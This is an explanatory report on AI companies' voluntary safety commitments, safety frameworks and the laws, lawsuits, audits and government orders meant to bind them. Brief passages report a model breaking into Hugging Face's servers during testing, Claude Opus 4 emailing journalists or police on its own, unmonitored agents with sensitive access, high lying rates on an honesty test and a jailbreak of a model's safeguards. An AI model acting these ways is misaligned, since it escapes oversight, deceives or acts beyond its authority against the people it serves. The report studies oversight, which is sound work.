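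Outsiders can't settle this. Disappearing messages may hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages might have cleared the three. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping model designs from rivals and foreign spies, but it has not published what the three shared or which policy they broke.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is entirely true. Neither METR nor Redwood Research is on the law's list of recipients, so they would probably need to show that they had also raised a danger inside the company or with the authorities. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter describes two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring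 its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast. If that is accurate, an outside recipient mattered most in this kind of case, because the warning had reached the right people inside the company and they didn't act on it.

### When AI agents do the research

All of these levers depend on a person doing the research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People still chose the tasks and dealt with the failures, so laboratories are some way from running without scientists. But software could make more and more of the decisions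 that a code of ethics addresses, such as whether to run a risky test.

An AI agent has no membership, grant, license or liberty to lose, so the conventional answer is to apply the norm to the person who uses it. In 2024, a group of 24 scientists and other experts took this view in an editorial that Jamieson and colleagues reprint, asking scientists to disclose their use of AI and verify what it produces. A biologist who has a chatbot draft a paragraph can do both. A researcher who supervises dozens of agents overnight is closer to the benefits reviewer with 2,000 cases a day, because she can take responsibility in good faith for work she has had no time to check.

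A norm can also apply to the company that trains the agent, and the company can write that norm into the specification the agent learns from. The agent might then follow the ACM code more reliably than the developers McNamara and colleagues tested, though training can't guarantee this. The company can also log every command the agent gives, whereas it could never log a human scientist's thoughts. A rule for automated research should therefore probably cover the company as well as the supervisor, and require the company to keep those logs and show them to an inspector.

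Logs don't fully replace witnesses, though. Suppose 20 researchers work on a dangerous project and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 88%. If three people with agents can do the same work, that chance falls to 27%. The agents might report problems themselves. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic warned that such reports could be wrong if users gave the model misleading information. Even if developers made the reports reliable, the company under suspicion would usually decide whether its agents could send them.

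## Do technology companies keep their voluntary promises?

AI companies have been making public promises about safety since at least 2023, and some of their staff have just helped write the Dumfries House Principles. Breaking any of these promises carries no legal penalty. Researchers have compared several of the older promises with what the companies published or did afterwards. Companies did fairly well when a promise took little effort and outsiders could easily see whether it was kept. They did worst on protecting their models from theft. The leading companies have since weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

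### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, to guard the models' weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated pictures and sound. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the announcement, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

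The government never set up a way to monitor the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. The scores are based on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

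A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it scored zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A company has good reason not to describe how it catches spies among its staff, and some of the 16 companies do little model development, so they have few weights to guard. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies protect their weights and a better measure of how much they had shown the public.

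The scores could also be too generous. Little evidence is needed to show that a company "advances AI safety research", and OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing so before they promised to. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

The original commitments were also narrower than they sounded. Most covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose models stayed slightly behind GPT-4 could have ignored those commitments without breaking its word. In September 2023 the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model.

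### Safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies describing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024. The others had until a summit in Paris in February 2025, but eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still hadn't published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

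*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that existed at the time against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and one of the researchers had helped to write it. The scores cover only what companies had written, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

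Their findings about wording are more useful than the total scores. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", which a company can define for itself. This makes it hard for anyone else to prove that a company broke its promise.

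Immature science explains only part of the low scores. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could copy other industries by appointing an executive to manage risk or having internal auditors check the work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Even when a promise is precise, a company can dispute what it covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply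 to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it meant to require them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

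Gallagher chose these cases because they looked bad. Someone would have to examine every release, including the uneventful ones, to know how often companies follow their frameworks.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, five of which also answered a survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

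| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The experts chose their own weights and the institute kept individual grades confidential, so small differences shouldn't count for much. The institute also favors slowing AI down, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to being too dangerous, but readers can check that against the companies' own documents.

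### What happened to the pledges to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pledge in 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

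Anthropic did retain a conditional promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic develops a model that could do the work of a large team of top researchers but can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safety case matches theirs. But it has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is the one that the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* describes.

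Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so if it paused and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

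Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the protections it might need later also seemed impossible for one company to provide alone. The strictest security standard in a RAND report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

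Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but any company that would have to stop work after finding a danger has a reason not to find it. This is a good argument against letting a company decide whether it has crossed its own threshold, but a weaker one against having thresholds, since somebody else could do the testing.

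Whether Anthropic broke its promise is disputed. It changed the policy in public, before reaching the levels where it expected to have trouble complying, and it had always said that the policy would evolve. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The new version also fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high, which made no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could reply that companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. If so, a signatory can avoid breaking that promise by changing its thresholds, which makes the promise much weaker.

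The other companies' documents also mostly support the institute's finding. In its original framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 edition, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind now describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, but the institute counts Meta among the companies that have since retreated.

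In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each would act only if its main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

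If companies won't restrain themselves alone, they might do so together. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies and President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company agreed to:

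1. monitor its models during training and use, particularly for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure that they don't break into other people's systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

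The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the main deadlines, and *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds the roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

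| Deadline | What each company should do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical controls, and roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Which "critical areas" the controls will cover |
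| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether the public will learn what it finds |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments. A company could meet the first auditing deadline by hiring a friendly consultancy on 31 December to examine one minor product, and it could keep the results private.

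Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what the task force would do if a company failed to take responsibility.

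The government could still punish a company for breaking the accord. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass a president who signed the accord with them. But this kind of threat is unpredictable, and an administration could also use it against a company that had kept its promises but annoyed the president in some other way.

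Supporters of the accord see it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step", although it left questions unanswered. Because six rivals made the same promises, none has to fear that hiring an auditor will put it at a disadvantage to the other five. However, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

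Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. The accord does little about the race, because none of its dated commitments requires a company to slow down. But it does give outsiders some facts to check. For example, by February anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

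### What an outside check can find

METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has already reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March 2026 review covered two versions of the report because Anthropic had revised it in the meantime. In another review, METR (2026) concluded that a report from Anthropic did not adequately support the company's argument that models that automate research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

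*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier. So a company can fail to keep a safety promise without knowing it, and in that case asking its executives would not reveal the failure.

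METR's review of the argument about automated research went further than the study by Wang and colleagues, who counted only what companies had published. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material, and METR judged whether the argument in Anthropic's risk report supported its conclusion rather than just checking that the report had been published.

METR's access still depended on permission. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic chooses its reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism. The policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could greatly speed up research and leaves out important information. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require one. The policy does not let a critical reviewer stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision.

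In a trial for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR said that, with few exceptions, which the report identifies, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions from publication. Companies can therefore let an outsider examine some of their most sensitive work and publish the results.

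A company that discloses its faults exposes itself to criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through several embarrassing disclosures from August, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A competitor that published nothing would have escaped this criticism. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, which at least removes that advantage.

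### Why companies keep some promises and not others

The first advantage of voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and some of its main rules will not apply until December 2027. The White House got dated commitments from six companies about two months after they signed the accord. But companies don't always keep their promises on time. xAI published its full framework six months late, and eight of the Seoul signatories were even later.

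Flexibility is also useful, because tests of AI models go out of date within months. Anthropic came to think a fixed list of controls for future models would be too rigid. But the same flexibility that lets a company improve a test also lets it drop a promise to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, which helps outsiders tell improved tests from weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

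The best defense of voluntary promises is that they prepare the way for laws. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since made such frameworks compulsory for some developers. Anthropic also says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it introduced in May 2025. These are considerable achievements for a document with no legal force, although Anthropic is assessing itself. But legislators may copy the companies' vague wording along with their good ideas.

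Companies seem to do best at keeping promises they can fulfill once, in public and at little cost. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies did best on measures such as watermarks, which help people recognize AI-generated content, and worst on the security of model weights. A company can announce a watermark as a product feature, while protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service takes years of spending that customers never see. Part of this difference comes from measurement, because researchers can more easily confirm promises that companies keep in public.

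The pledges to pause don't have that problem, because anyone could read them and see when they changed. But public attention wasn't enough to protect them. Keeping them would have meant falling behind competitors, and the companies rewrote them before that happened. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and allow the public to verify them. This should help with promises such as protecting model weights or hiring auditors. A promise to give up a lead probably also needs to cover every serious competitor, with a penalty large enough that none of them gains by breaking it.

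## Can law bind technology companies?

Unlike the companies' own promises, a law can cover every serious competitor at once and punish those that break it. Lawmakers and courts have four main options: regulate companies in advance, make them pay for harm afterwards, require outside audits, or order them to stop. Governments have now tried or scheduled all four. A direct order from the US government worked fastest in 2026, but it had the weakest legal basis.

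### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control, protect the model, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

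A code of practice spells out how to comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must send the Commission a safety report before they release an advanced model. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it can expect more questions from the Commission.

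The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can go through four steps:

1. demand documents and information;
2. evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary;
3. order the company to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market;
4. fine the company.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks the main rules or gives the Commission misleading answers. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. In the earlier example of a company that gained $200 million by skipping safety tests, a 3% fine was a deterrent only if the chance of paying it exceeded one third. The power to withdraw a model may frighten companies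 more, because withdrawal would cut them off from some 450 million people.

The Act names who must act, and its sanctions are large enough to matter. It is weaker on the other two conditions, that somebody can observe a breach and that an enforcer is willing to act on it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the Commission to be able to verify test results and the amount of compute a company used. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

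Enforcement has begun slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A week later, the Commission announced that it had questioned more than 30 companies, a preliminary step before any formal investigation (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed since. It was still gathering information late that month, and nobody yet knows whether it will fine a large American company.

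It may also lack the legal power to punish the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests "in real world conditions". A model that breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world, so the exemption may not protect the companies, though they could reply that they never meant to test it there.

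The AI Office is small for this work. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people. Christoph cites a recommendation that the part overseeing general-purpose models should have at least 160 staff by 2030. National authorities, which will enforce many of the other rules, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

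Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the rules that most affect ordinary people, those for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring. They were due in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July amendment delayed them until December 2027 or later, partly because the technical standards were late. Until then, job applicants whom software wrongly rejects will lack most of the Act's protection. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

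### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier developers.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with extra duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026. Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
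| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | In force from 1 January 2027. Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | In force from the start of 2027. Audits from 2028 |

The California and New York laws depend mostly on embarrassment, because their penalties are small for a large company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales. California would have to prove 200 separate violations to cancel out a gain of $200 million.

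SB 53 lets the state penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which the voluntary system couldn't do. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, but the state attorney general can take such a dispute to court, where a judge would decide what the company's framework means.

SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but each company writes its own framework and can change it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as several have done, without breaking the law.

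### China's rules for AI services

China regulated chatbots before Europe or America did. Since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

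The technical standard behind the assessment is much more exact than anything in SB 53. A company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another 500 cover ordinary subjects, including sensitive ones such as Chinese history and politics. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, and an official can run both tests in an afternoon.

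Companies also have good reason to believe that China will enforce its rules. In 2022 the same regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, after keeping Didi's app out of app stores for a year. It also fined two of the company's top executives.

By the four conditions, these may be the most binding rules on AI companies anywhere, but they don't always require companies to serve the public. Models must uphold "core socialist values", so an honest answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre breaks the rules. The same regulator has also drafted rules requiring a person to take over from a companion chatbot when a user talks about suicide, a requirement as human-centered as any in Europe. Users who disagree with the regulator's priorities can't do much about them. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public,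 so they don't cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

### Suing over harm

Anyone harmed by a technology company can sue under liability law, even if regulators are unwilling to act. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must usually prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must instead prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

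Causation is the hardest part of the chatbot cases, since the company can argue that the user made the fatal decision. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet ChatGPT kept discussing suicide methods with him. OpenAI answered that he had evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

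Families of people hurt in the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who have sued OpenAI argue instead that the company should have warned someone about the attacker, an 18-year-old who killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the threat wasn't imminent enough.

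Courts have recognized such a duty before. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to protect that person. The duty is harder to apply to OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and doesn't know them as a therapist knows a patient. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, 100 of them are planning a killing, and a filter catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. The police would get about 1,100 false reports for every true one, all from private conversations. It seems more sensible to limit the duty to accounts that an employee has read and banned for planning violence. That duty might have covered the Tumbler Ridge account.

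Courts have so far answered only parts of this question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let her treat the app as a product and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict. Also in May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist hadn't believed it and the host couldn't show any damage.

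In the case with the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The harm was easy to trace, and American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work without proof of what the author lost. A family suing over a teenager's death gets no similar help in showing why the teenager died. European plaintiffs should soon get some help from a new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

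Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap if an insurer were willing to sell the policy. Liability also fails if a catastrophe leaves no working courts where victims can sue.

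That is presumably why some plaintiffs are suing before any harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, under which a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may meet that requirement even though the disaster they fear hasn't happened, because in 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer on the ground that the association's staff had spent time dealing with the insurer's policy. They would then have to persuade a judge that building a legal product is unfair, and that a court rather than a legislature should halt an industry.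 They will probably lose, but if the case survives long enough, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

### Audits that the law requires

Regulators and plaintiffs both need to know what happened inside the company, and an auditor could tell them. SB 315, which the governor has signed, will make Illinois the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European code already asks for something close to an audit. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their most advanced models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They can skip this if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could let most signatories avoid evaluation for some time, because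 few qualified evaluators exist.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some plants at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. A legislature could copy this for AI by taxing developers to fund the audits and letting a regulator assign the auditors.

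Access matters as much as pay for outside evaluators. METR saw unpublished material at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, while the European AI Office can demand access or appoint its own experts. In its first requests, the office asked companies what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the recommendations, according to the certification firm Nemko Digital.

An auditor also needs a specific claim to certify or reject. No auditor could honestly certify that a model is safe, since even 10,000 clean tests leave room for rare failures. But an auditor could certify that the company ran the tests in its framework, or refuse to if it hadn't. EU law already works this way for the largest online platforms, which must pay for a yearly audit that ends in a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. American regulators generally won't accept a listed company's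 accounts without a clean opinion, whereas a frontier developer that gets a bad audit can normally release its model anyway. Lawmakers could change that by making a clean opinion a condition of release, though the auditor would then face intense pressure to sign.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit of software that largely replaces human judgment in hiring, but each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

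### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter as barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

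Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had only led Fable to identify some software flaws, which weaker models could also find, and to write one demonstration attack, which every model it tested could also write. If Anthropic is right about those tests, suspending Fable did little to keep the information from attackers.

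The department relied on export controls, which allow it to notify a single company, without warning, that it needs a license to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that these controls fit the case poorly. The department's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Fable's users receive only its answers, never the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exported the model. The government could argue that rivals can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, but its own rules don't normally treat potential access to a technology as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the existing controls already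 covered it.

No court decided the question. A legal technology company that used the models sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

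This order met all four conditions. It named Anthropic, anyone could see whether Fable was still running, violating export controls can bring 20 years in prison, and the government was clearly willing to act. It also got results that years of voluntary commitments hadn't. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners when the government asked, although its chief executive complained about the process.

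But the order didn't specify what a company would have to do to avoid a similar one. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defense secretary, who had already banned Anthropic from Pentagon work, celebrated the order. This makes political misuse of such orders a realistic worry. The think tank CEPA points out that the suspension also hurt people using the models to defend their networks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and of milder remedies. The European procedure has both, but it would probably have taken months to do what the Commerce Department did in an evening.

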